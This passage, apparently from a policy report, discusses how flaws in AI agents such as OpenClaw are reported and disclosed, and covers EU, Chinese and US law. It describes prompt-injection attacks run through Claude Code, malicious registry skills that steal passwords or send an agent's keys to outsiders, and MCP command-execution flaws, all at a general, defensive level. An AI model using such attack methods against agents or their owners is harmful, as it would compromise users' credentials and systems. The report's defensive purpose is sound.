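FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in June 2026, is meant to save finders from filling in a separate form for every company. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

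The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't send the report itself, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter must fill in six fields and can add details in others. When the reporter names an affected model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer and other suitable recipients, such as coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. It then sends the same machine-readable report to each recipient the reporter chooses. The reporter can also download the report and send it personally.

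This could have helped Guan, who had to report the same problem to three companies. Hobbyist agents are harder to cover because Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from one company's model to products built on it, and most personal agents are such products. Also, if a volunteer project isn't among the recipients, the finder still has to look for its address. Researchers helped improve the form by trying early versions with flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

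Sending a report to more people also makes it harder to keep secret. If six recipients each had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. The recipients may also disagree about when to publish. For prompt injection, a finder could send the full attack text only to those who need it to build a defence, and warn owners about the dangerous settings right away.

### When the author of the code is the attacker

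There is no point reporting a malicious skill privately to its author and waiting for a fix. OpenClaw's users get skills from ClawHub, a public registry where anyone could upload one. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Most of the campaign's skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube video summarisers. Their instructions told users to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords and other data. Criminals can rent the Mac version of this malware for $500 to $1,000 a month. The six other malicious skills used different tricks. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's keys to an outsider, while two hid a backdoor into the computer in code that otherwise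 seemed to work.

Reports differ widely on how many ClawHub skills are malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. The share that day may have been even lower if the 824 included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites a figure of about 17% from another company, Bitdefender. That figure covers only the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks, not the later, larger registry.

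*ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives the highest total, at least 1,184 malicious skills. This seems to include every malicious skill that had ever appeared, even those no longer available. Antiy also reports that 3,498 skills remained after a large removal. Antiy may have counted these earlier in February, while the registry was still growing, so the difference of about 7,000 between this figure and Koi's 10,700 should not be taken as the number of skills ClawHub removed.

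These totals don't show how many criminals or victims there were. One group can upload the same skill under dozens of names, as ClawHavoc did, and a skill has no victims if nobody installs it. An audit of nearly 4,000 skills, cited by The Next Web, found critical security problems in 13.4%. That figure is easy to confuse with these totals, but it covers security flaws in general, including honest mistakes. An honest author can fix a mistake, so it's reasonable to report it privately and wait a short time.

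Koi gave ClawHub's security team the full list of malicious skills and published the names. At about the same time, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills*. Antiy found that the registry had hidden some malicious skills from search but had missed others. User reports help with obvious fraud, but a skill that does its advertised job while stealing passwords may not get any complaints.

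Publishing the names immediately was the right decision. The attackers had written the skills themselves, so waiting would only have given them more time to find victims. People who had already installed a skill also needed to know, because removing it from the registry doesn't remove it from their computers. They have to delete it and any program it installed, then replace the passwords and keys it could have stolen.

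Waiting a few hours can be reasonable if it lets the registry remove a whole group of skills at once, before the attackers notice and upload copies under new names. The finder also needs time to check the evidence, because a false accusation could ruin an honest author's reputation. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov checked every result in the first audit before Koi published the list. Neither reason justifies waiting for weeks once the finder is sure.

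It made sense to tell the people who ran ClawHub privately first about weaknesses in the registry itself, because they could address them. For example, they could make it harder to inflate download counts, which O'Reilly had shown was easy.

### When the owner says it is meant to work that way

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools and databases. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. Anthropic's official MCP development kits let a program start a tool on the same computer by running a command.

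In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that this was a serious flaw. If a product built with the kits lets an outsider change the settings that contain the command, the outsider can run anything on that computer. OX found this mistake in many products and ran commands on six live services. It asked Anthropic several times to change the kits, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX then told Anthropic it would publish, and reports that Anthropic didn't object.

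OX's best argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. A change to the kits could protect all of their products, including ones nobody has examined, once the developers adopt the change. OX proposed that the kits either run only commands that a developer has listed in advance in a separate file or accept only commands from an approved list.

Anthropic's position can be defended on the grounds that this feature is meant to start programs. A command line also runs whatever someone types into it, and people usually secure it by keeping strangers away from it. OX reports that Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what goes into it. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this explanation comes from OX, and that Anthropic's only word on record is "expected". Anthropic may have had better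 reasons that it didn't make public.

OX's own findings also cast doubt on its proposal for lists of approved commands. Upsonic, one of the products OX examined, already had such a list, and OX got around it by giving an approved program unexpected options. OpenClaw's command checks had similar trouble. Requiring developers to declare complete commands in advance would be safer, but it would break products that need to choose commands while running.

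OX counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. These figures are less useful for settling the dispute, because a server is in danger only if an outsider can influence the command, and OX hasn't shown that this is true of all of them. Still, OX demonstrated the problem in enough products to make a change to the kits worth considering. Developers often copy the simplest example, so a safer default could help even if the present design is defensible.

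Once an owner has considered a report and refused to change anything, there is no point in waiting 90 days for a patch. The finder can ask someone else to review the decision, in this case the foundation that now looks after MCP. But the developers of affected products still need time to protect their users. OX made more than 30 private reports to such projects. When it published, its table of ten affected products listed three as patched, six as "reported" and one as having a warning. Publishing the general problem therefore risked leading attackers to products that weren't ready, but it also let the owners of exposed servers take them offline and warned developers who were about to make the same mistake.

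### Do CVE records fit these problems?

A CVE record is most useful when it lists a product, the affected versions and a version that fixes the problem. Prompt injection as a whole doesn't fit, because almost every agent would be affected and none would have a complete fix. But a record can cover a specific attack on a specific agent. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers used prompt injection to run commands through Anthropic's Claude Code, and that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 after several patches. The companies in Guan's case could probably have done something similar for their agents. They would have needed to state in the record which attack the update blocks, or owners might think the update had made their agent immune to prompt injection.

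CVE records are a poor fit for malicious skills, which have no safe version to install. OpenClaw's own advisories didn't make up for this. Suwansathit and colleagues counted only 28 about plugins and skills by mid-April, but Koi had found 824 malicious skills two months earlier. Even if each advisory had described a different one, together they would have covered only about 3% of those skills.

It would suit owners better if the agent automatically checked skills against a list of malicious ones. It should check each skill before installing it and keep checking afterwards, because a skill may turn out to be malicious months later. Koi offers a skill called Clawdex that can check both new and installed skills, but it only helps owners who know about it. They also have to be sure it is the real one, since Koi found fake security scanners among the malicious skills.

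For MCP, the CVE system covered individual products but not the disputed design. OX Security lists ten products with CVE numbers, although its table gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same number, so at least one entry is probably wrong. An owner of LiteLLM, for example, can learn from these records to install the patched version, but a developer starting a new product with the same kits gets no warning. A single record for MCP itself would reach more people, but it would also flag products whose developers had used the feature safely, and there would be no fixed version to recommend.

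## What does the law require of hobbyists, companies and researchers?

The waiting periods that CERT/CC and Project Zero use are their own policies, so missing one is not in itself illegal for a maintainer. The European Union and China have laws on reporting flaws, but these mostly apply to companies that supply products. The United States has no general duty to report flaws, and its law matters more to researchers, who can get into legal trouble for testing other people's systems.

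### Europe's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's security law for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

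ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives three deadlines:

- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack or incident.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with an initial assessment.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

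A researcher's private report doesn't start the reporting deadline, however bad the flaw is, unless it includes evidence of an attack. So even if the law had applied in January and OpenClaw had been a commercial product, its leaking token would not have required a report on that ground. Once there is evidence, the deadline applies even if no fix exists. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, warns that a customer complaint or a news story can start the deadline, and that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September.

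The early warning reveals very little. ENISA's form for it has only five compulsory entries: the type of notification, which of the three reports it is, the manufacturer, the product and a title. The manufacturer must also list the EU countries where the product is available, if it knows them. It doesn't have to describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit until the 72-hour report.

Reports go through a single website to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer is based. That team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. A manufacturer outside the EU uses the country of its EU representative. If it has none, it uses the country of its importer, then of its distributor, then of most of its users. The maker of a self-hosted agent may not know where its users are, but the law requires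 manufacturers only to use the information they have.

Collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place creates a risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the collection "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, including when the flaw is going through coordinated disclosure, so reporting to the authorities doesn't have to end an embargo.

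The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may tell them instead. This part of the law could help people running agents at home the most. But a project with no list of users can't email everyone, as a company with customer accounts can, so it can only post a notice that users may not see.

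Markovic (2026) reported on 14 September, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, that the website was running. ENISA doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received, and its first compulsory report on trends isn't due until September 2028. In August, ENISA said that companies' own software wouldn't be able to file reports automatically at first. It planned to add voluntary reporting only after 11 September.

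### A volunteer, a foundation and a company with the same agent

The CRA covers products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". It doesn't cover unpaid developers who publish an agent for free, or people who contribute code to a project that somebody else controls. The second exclusion would have applied to most of OpenClaw's 600 contributors even if the project had been commercial.

The developer's position is less clear when a project brings in money. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), donations that exceed a project's costs can point to commercial activity, but donations accepted without the intention of making a profit should not count. The European Commission's guidance of 27 July, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), is more generous. It allows a donation link even if donations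 exceed the project's costs, unless donating is in practice required to get the software. Under the guidance, selling support separately doesn't by itself make the free program commercial, whereas the regulation treats support sold for more than its cost as a possible sign of commercial activity. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer who earns well from support has some reason to be careful, as does one who uses a free agent to sell other services, such as paid skills.

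A foundation may be an "open-source software steward", which is a company, foundation or other legal person that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. An individual can't be a steward, so OpenClaw could not have had one in January unless an organisation had already taken on that role. Its planned foundation would probably qualify if companies build the agent into their products and regularly contribute code or money. If the agent were only for hobbyists, the foundation might have no duties.

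The European Commission says stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents. They don't face fines. It is unclear whether they have to report yet. ENISA's FAQ gives them the same deadlines as manufacturers, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes their duty as starting "once applicable". The duty seems more likely to start on 11 December 2027, because it comes from Article 24 of the law, which is not among the parts that took effect early.

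The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, criticises the law for assuming that a steward imposes policies on a project. In many projects, the volunteers who write the code influence the foundation instead, because they can ignore it or leave. A foundation that promises to handle reports within a week can't order an unpaid maintainer to meet that deadline.

The CRA usually doesn't apply to a company that sells a hosted version if customers use the agent only through a website. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. If the company also supplies an app that needs its servers to work, the app is a product under the CRA and the servers count as part of it, so the company could have to report an exploited flaw in either. A company that sells a downloadable version is a manufacturer under the CRA.

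noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* puts the maximum fine for manufacturers that breach the essential security requirements at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to reporting failures, although micro and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. A separate product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may also require manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by missing security updates. It exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity.

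### China wants to know before anyone attacks

China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that provides a network product in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it, whereas the European duty begins only after an attack. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw well before a fix exists.

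The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't oblige them to. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has a fix, unless they and the provider have assessed the need together and reported it to the ministry and the police ministry, which then make their own assessment. The rules also forbid publishing tools made for exploiting a flaw, or giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

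A Chinese researcher could therefore report a flaw to OpenClaw's maintainers in private, but if the maintainers didn't answer, the researcher couldn't take it to CERT/CC or sell it to the Zero Day Initiative. A Chinese researcher who, like O'Reilly, had found Moltbook's database open and received no reply from the company couldn't lawfully have announced it on X.

The main criticism is that the state can use the reports for spying. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces how reports to the industry ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rules probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Microsoft inferred this from timing, since outsiders can't see which reports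 the hackers had read, but the routes Cary and Del Rosso describe make it plausible.

In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used worldwide, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. This followed the usual custom, but Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should report to the ministry at the same time as the maintainer. If they do, the government will know about a flaw by the second day of a volunteer maintainer's embargo.

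### What Belgium and China told OpenClaw's owners

Both governments could warn the public about OpenClaw without these laws. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) came out on 2 February, three days after the stable release that fixed the leaking token. It told owners to install the update "with the highest priority, after thorough testing", to watch more closely for suspicious activity, and to report intrusions. It also said that updating doesn't undo an earlier break-in, and that there was no evidence of attacks so far.

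The Belgian warning attributes most of the danger to pages the agent opens, while the project's advisory describes a link that opens in the owner's browser. The instruction to update was right in either case, but an owner who read only the warning might have been careful about what the agent browsed and still clicked the link.

China's industry ministry issued a warning on 5 February after finding people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* reports that the ministry asked organisations to check which of their systems were reachable from the internet and to set up proper authentication and access control, but did not ban OpenClaw.

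This was good advice for the open gateways, but it didn't address the malicious link, which worked on closed gateways too. Belgium's advice to update dealt with both problems. But few hobbyists read either body's announcements, and nobody seems to have measured whether more people updated afterwards.

China went further in March. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the national emergency response team called the agent's default settings "extremely fragile" while the big Chinese cloud platforms were all offering one-click installation. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* cites a Bloomberg report that the government had told state agencies and enterprises not to install it on office computers. Guidelines published on 22 March were addressed to cloud providers and developers as well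 as users (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

### American law and the people who test software

No general US federal law requires people who give software away to fix or report its flaws. CISA's patching directives apply to federal agencies, not software developers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises its agent as secure and ignores known flaws takes a legal risk. A hobbyist who doesn't sell or promise anything faces much less risk, and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty. State law may require someone who runs a service like Moltbook to notify users of a data breach, but these laws often don't cover a leak of email addresses alone.

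Researchers face more legal risk from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Testing OpenClaw on their own computers is fairly safe, because they own the machines and the licence allows changes to the code. Testing Moltbook was riskier for Wiz and O'Reilly, because it ran on somebody else's computers and nobody had invited them to test it.

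They would have had a decent defence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a yes-or-no question of whether a person is allowed access. Moltbook had set no rules about what visitors could see in its database, so one could argue that access was allowed. A prosecutor could answer that nobody reading strangers' private messages would think the site's owner had meant to allow it. The court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether written rules can too.

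Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Demanding money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. Wiz reported the flaw at once and published only after the repairs, which fits this policy well. Changing other people's posts to demonstrate the flaw would have been harder to defend than reading a few rows of data. When 404 Media tested the flaw, it altered only O'Reilly's account, with his permission. That limited the harm, though he couldn't give permission on Moltbook's behalf.

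The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue under the same act if it has lost at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion. A volunteer who finds a vulnerability may give up after the first letter from a lawyer, even with a good chance of winning. A project or website can remove much of this risk by publishing a promise not to take legal action against people who test within stated limits.

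Copyright law and model companies' terms of use also complicate the testing of AI systems. US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks on software, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed that exemption but declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. A researcher looking for a way to steal an agent's keys therefore has stronger legal protection than one studying how to make a model produce biased or harmful output. Someone who tests prompt injection on their own agent still sends the attack text through the model company's service, and the company may close their account under its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that this threat discourages independent testing, and asked companies to protect good-faith researchers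 from both lawsuits and suspensions.

In Europe, anyone may report a flaw voluntarily under the CRA, and the report itself can't increase their liability or create new duties for them. But the CRA doesn't make the testing legal if the finder broke a national hacking law to discover the flaw.

### Who has no duty at all

When a volunteer-built agent spreads, most of the people who could limit the damage have no duty under these rules to report or fix its flaws. In Europe, these people include the unpaid author, the contributors and anyone who publishes a free fork as a hobby. Code-hosting sites and package registries are also outside the CRA if they only host the software without supplying it commercially. An individual owner can leave an old version running for years.

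Hosting companies are a more surprising omission, because they could contact the owners of exposed servers. They are left out because renting out a server doesn't make a company the manufacturer of the software its customers run on it. Their position is less clear when they offer one-click installation of an agent, since they choose the version and settings, and a regulator could argue that they are supplying the agent as part of a paid service.

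Finders have no duty to report under the CRA either, even when they hold proof of an attack, because the law puts that duty on a product's manufacturer or steward. Amazon had the records of the MONAI Label break-in on 10 September, one day before the CRA's reporting rules began. Even a day later, it would have had no duty to report, because it was neither MONAI Label's manufacturer nor its steward.

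From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component of its product must tell the component's maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. A volunteer whose agent is built into a commercial product could then receive finished patches rather than only reports of flaws. The volunteer would not have to use the patches, and the rule would not help maintainers whose agents no company uses.

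## Which disclosure rules would suit fast-spreading AI agents?

Most people who could limit the damage from a flaw in a hobbyist's agent have no legal duty to act, so a lot depends on the rules that finders and maintainers adopt voluntarily. AI laboratories have written some of the most detailed new rules, because their models now find thousands of flaws in other people's software.

### What the laboratories promise

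Anthropic is cutting its normal wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for flaws it rates high or critical, and to 45 for others. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company explains that it had assumed people would write fixes slowly and few others would find the same flaw. It reports more of these repeat discoveries as models improve, but gives no rate.

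| Step | Reports made before 2027 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a serious flaw without a fix | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw without a fix | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publication of full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for a flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

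Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A person normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it, and the company includes a candidate patch where it can. It also tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

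Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or 12% of those reported, though many reports were recent. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed. But Anthropic also hadn't published some serious flaws that were past its 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Even a finder with a firm deadline may hesitate to publish an unfixed flaw.

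OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadlines. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if the maintainer hasn't acted with reasonable diligence. It may also inform CISA or similar bodies without informing the public. This lets OpenAI give a volunteer maintainer more time, but neither the maintainer nor the agents' owners can tell how long OpenAI will keep a flaw secret.

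CERT/CC and Project Zero set fixed disclosure deadlines. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, which suggests a firm deadline can work, at least with vendors that have paid staff.

### What researchers recommend

Anand, who was the eleventh person to report a flaw in an online shop, wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies and to start counting time when a report arrives, not when staff triage it. According to The Decoder, he also urges researchers to push for shorter deadlines and administrators to install patches immediately. Most of this assumes somebody is on duty. OpenClaw's gateway alone had a critical flaw about every eleven days in early 2026, and a volunteer with a job can't respond immediately that often.

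Madhavapeddy also wants faster fixes. An agent's maintainer can deliver them more easily than the maintainer of a library like his, because owners run the agent itself and it can include an updater. He also quotes Pesoli and colleagues, who argue that maintainers' capacity to check, prioritise and release fixes is now the scarce resource.

Syed and Khan focus more on who may decide to publish. In their proposed system, a person approves one version of the evidence, one text and one set of recipients. If any of these changes, a person has to approve the disclosure again. An AI system may summarise evidence and draft fixes, but can't approve a disclosure or change an embargo.

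They also require different evidence for different steps. A private report needs credible observations and a human reviewer, while a public advisory needs stronger checks and several approvals. In an emergency, one on-call person can issue a shorter notice that contains only defensive advice.

Syed and Khan's program accepted all 25 valid requests in a test and rejected all 650 invalid ones. But they made up both the requests and the rules, so the test shows only that the program follows the rules. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that their design would reduce attacks or speed up disclosure. Most volunteers couldn't manage the cryptographic signatures and independent laboratories in the design, but they could easily copy a short defensive notice.

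### Six rules for a popular agent

The rules below are this report's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted them as a set. Their numbers are judgements, some borrowed from the policies above. In these rules, a serious flaw is one that lets an outsider control an agent or read what the agent can read.

1. The maintainer aims to release a fix within 7 days. As long as nobody else seems to know about the flaw, the finder waits up to 30 days if it is serious and 45 if it isn't, with 14 more for a maintainer who is making progress.
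2. An attack, a second finder or a public patch ends the secrecy. The maintainer tells owners the same day how to protect themselves, and has at most 7 more days to release a fix.
3. The maintainer publishes the advisory with the fix. The finder holds back working exploits for up to 14 days after the fix, or after the deadline if there is no fix.
4. If the maintainer doesn't answer within three days, the finder contacts a coordinator, and then the hosting companies, registries and key issuers that can limit the harm. If a live website is leaking data, the finder waits only a few hours.
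5. Finders confirm each flaw, check for duplicates, agree on a pace and offer a patch.
6. A widely used project provides a private contact, safe default settings and automatic updates.

### Fixing a flaw in days

Nobody has measured how often two people find the same flaw in a new agent. If the chance that a second person finds it were 10% a week, it would be 36% over 30 days and 74% over 90. OpenClaw released a fix for its token leak in less than four days, so seven days is a realistic target for a project with active maintainers.

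A fix can be a stopgap. Silvanovich mentions vendors trying other remedies, such as temporarily disabling the affected code, which a volunteer can often do in an evening. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers could have stopped links from setting which gateway the control page connected to, and restored the feature later.

Short deadlines will lead to more hurried releases, some of which will break something or fix only part of the flaw. They may also wear volunteers out without producing fixes, since most reports sent in bulk already go unfixed.

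The 14-day extension helps a volunteer maintainer who has nearly finished a fix. If the extension also runs out, the finder should first publish only a description of the danger and the steps owners can take to protect themselves. This still puts pressure on the maintainer, but it lets owners decide whether to keep using an agent that nobody has time to repair.

Silvanovich rejects longer deadlines for less severe flaws, because severity doesn't affect the chance that an attacker will find them. That is true, but severity affects how much damage the attacker can do, and a volunteer with 50 reports has to leave some until later. Longer deadlines carry a risk, though, because attackers can combine several moderate flaws into a serious attack.

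### Warning owners once the secret is out

Once an attacker knows about a flaw, owners need simple advice immediately, and the technical details can follow later. The advice might be to switch the agent off or take it off the internet until the new version comes out.

An attack is the clearest sign that a vulnerability is no longer secret. When a third party published details of Dirty Frag in May, Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder. A public patch is nearly as clear a sign, since anyone can read it and ask a model what it fixes.

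A second finder who reports the flaw privately is weaker evidence, because that person is probably honest. But if a new finder turns up every week and one in ten is an attacker, the chance that at least one attacker finds the flaw is 10% in the next week and 34% over the next four weeks. That is a good reason to cut the remaining wait to a week and give owners protective advice that doesn't reveal the method.

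If a fifth of OpenClaw's 470 advisories had concerned flaws found by more than one finder, owners would have received 94 same-day warnings in 75 days. Maintainers should therefore send these warnings only for serious flaws and disclose the others in the advisory.

A warning may also help attackers find the flaw. Madhavapeddy cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. The comparison is useful because Madhavapeddy's own test of a vague hint had no control. Current models need less help than GPT-4, so the difference is probably smaller now. Even so, a warning should leave out which part of the program is at fault.

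Project Zero already publishes the vendor, product and report date of every flaw soon after reporting it, but these entries don't include instructions for owners. A volunteer project could use the short emergency notice from Syed and Khan's proposal, provided that at least two maintainers have permission to publish it. If only one does, the warning may be delayed while that person is asleep.

### Holding back the exploit

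An advisory should come out at the same time as the new version, because it gives owners a reason to update. A working exploit can be published later. According to an account on Willison's blog, a video about the PHP flaws helped people develop exploits faster in October.

Silvanovich objects that such a delay gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can now work from the patch. Two cases that Madhavapeddy cites support this. Nine hours after the advisory for a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, someone tried to exploit the flaw, although no exploit was public. For a flaw in Langflow, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

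However, Project Zero's deadline still delays the details when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly. If Project Zero had reported OpenClaw's leaking token under its present policy, it would have published the details more than 86 days after the stable release. Under the 30-day deadline planned for 2028, the gap would be more than 26 days. Dropping the extra waiting period mainly affects vendors who finish their fixes close to the deadline.

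Withholding the details for at most 14 days is a compromise. The delay may keep out less capable attackers, but at the usual rate of manual updates only about a fifth of owners would have installed the fix by the end of it. A longer delay would make work harder for people who build scanners or maintain altered copies. The finder can give them the details privately during the 14 days. Maintainers should write the advisory as if attackers already had an exploit, tell owners to update that day and describe the signs of a break-in. If somebody else publishes a working exploit, there is no reason to continue the delay.

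### When nobody answers

By early November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 (29%) of Anthropic's reports, although some had only just received them. Established projects can be slow too. According to a Wiz timeline reproduced by Willison, Wiz reported the PHP flaws on 24 August. The PHP team acknowledged the reports 28 days later, on 21 September, began developing a fix and released it on 21 October, 58 days after the reports. AWS saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were publicly disclosed.

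For an agent that spreads within weeks, even Anthropic's new limit of 15 days before it contacts a coordinator is rather long. Three days is enough to try two separate channels, such as the security address and a direct message, before contacting one. A volunteer maintainer may be away for those three days, but contacting a coordinator such as CERT/CC doesn't make the vulnerability public, and the maintainer would find its message on returning.

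If the flaw is serious and the coordinator gets no answer after a few more days, other companies may be able to help. A hosting company can warn its customers or block connections to exposed gateways. A package registry can stop offering the vulnerable version to new users. A model company can cancel leaked keys. None of these companies has to cooperate, and a customer who needs a blocked connection will complain.

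Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Syed and Khan acknowledge that even an authorised recipient can leak a secret, and no approval system can prevent that. Finders can limit the damage by sending each recipient only what it needs. A hosting company needs the affected versions and a way to recognise the gateway, and a key issuer needs the leaked keys, but neither needs an exploit. It also makes sense to require a new approval whenever the text or recipient list changes, because forwarding a report to a large mailing list takes only a few seconds.

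### Reports that a volunteer can use

A finder can check most flaws with the comparison Syed and Khan propose. The exploit should work on the vulnerable version but fail on a similar program without the flaw and, if a fix exists, on the repaired version. A crash alone isn't enough, since many crashes give an attacker nothing useful.

Checking a possible flaw takes time, during which the maintainer doesn't know about it. By early November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

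Maintainers may prefer to check findings themselves. When Anthropic reported its first Firefox flaw with a tested patch, its model had already found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla's staff asked for everything in bulk. A smaller team might regret asking for this. Curl's maintainers found that only five of the 45 vulnerabilities claimed by Anthropic's scanning service were real. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that the service sends unreviewed findings only to projects that opt in, which is a sensible condition.

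Sending reports in batches can cancel the benefit of a short deadline. Suppose a finder has 50 serious flaws and reports five immediately and five more each week. The last five go out on day 63, and their 30-day limit expires on day 93, three days later than if the finder had reported everything at once under the old 90-day rule. The finder can reduce this problem by sending the most dangerous flaws first, grouping those with the same cause, and immediately reporting any flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

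Finders should also search public bug reports and recent code changes for duplicates. They can't see each other's private reports, so some duplicates will remain. Competition for credit can tempt finders to publish early. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each finding before it releases the details. The hash can later prove that the finder had the report when the hash was published, without revealing the flaw.

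### What a popular project should provide

A project needs more than an email address for vulnerability reports once hosting companies offer one-click installation or downloads reach the tens of thousands. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed ways to reduce the harm from AI-discovered flaws. Established secure design practices had the best support, while proposals that rely on language models had the fewest measurements to support them. If OpenClaw had required a password from the start, many of its exposed gateways would have been safe from strangers without anyone having to disclose a flaw.

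Setting up a private contact takes an hour, but building an updater is a lot of work for volunteers. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra plan, which could help them write and test one. The offer doesn't pay them for their time, but hosting companies that earn money from an agent could reasonably do so.

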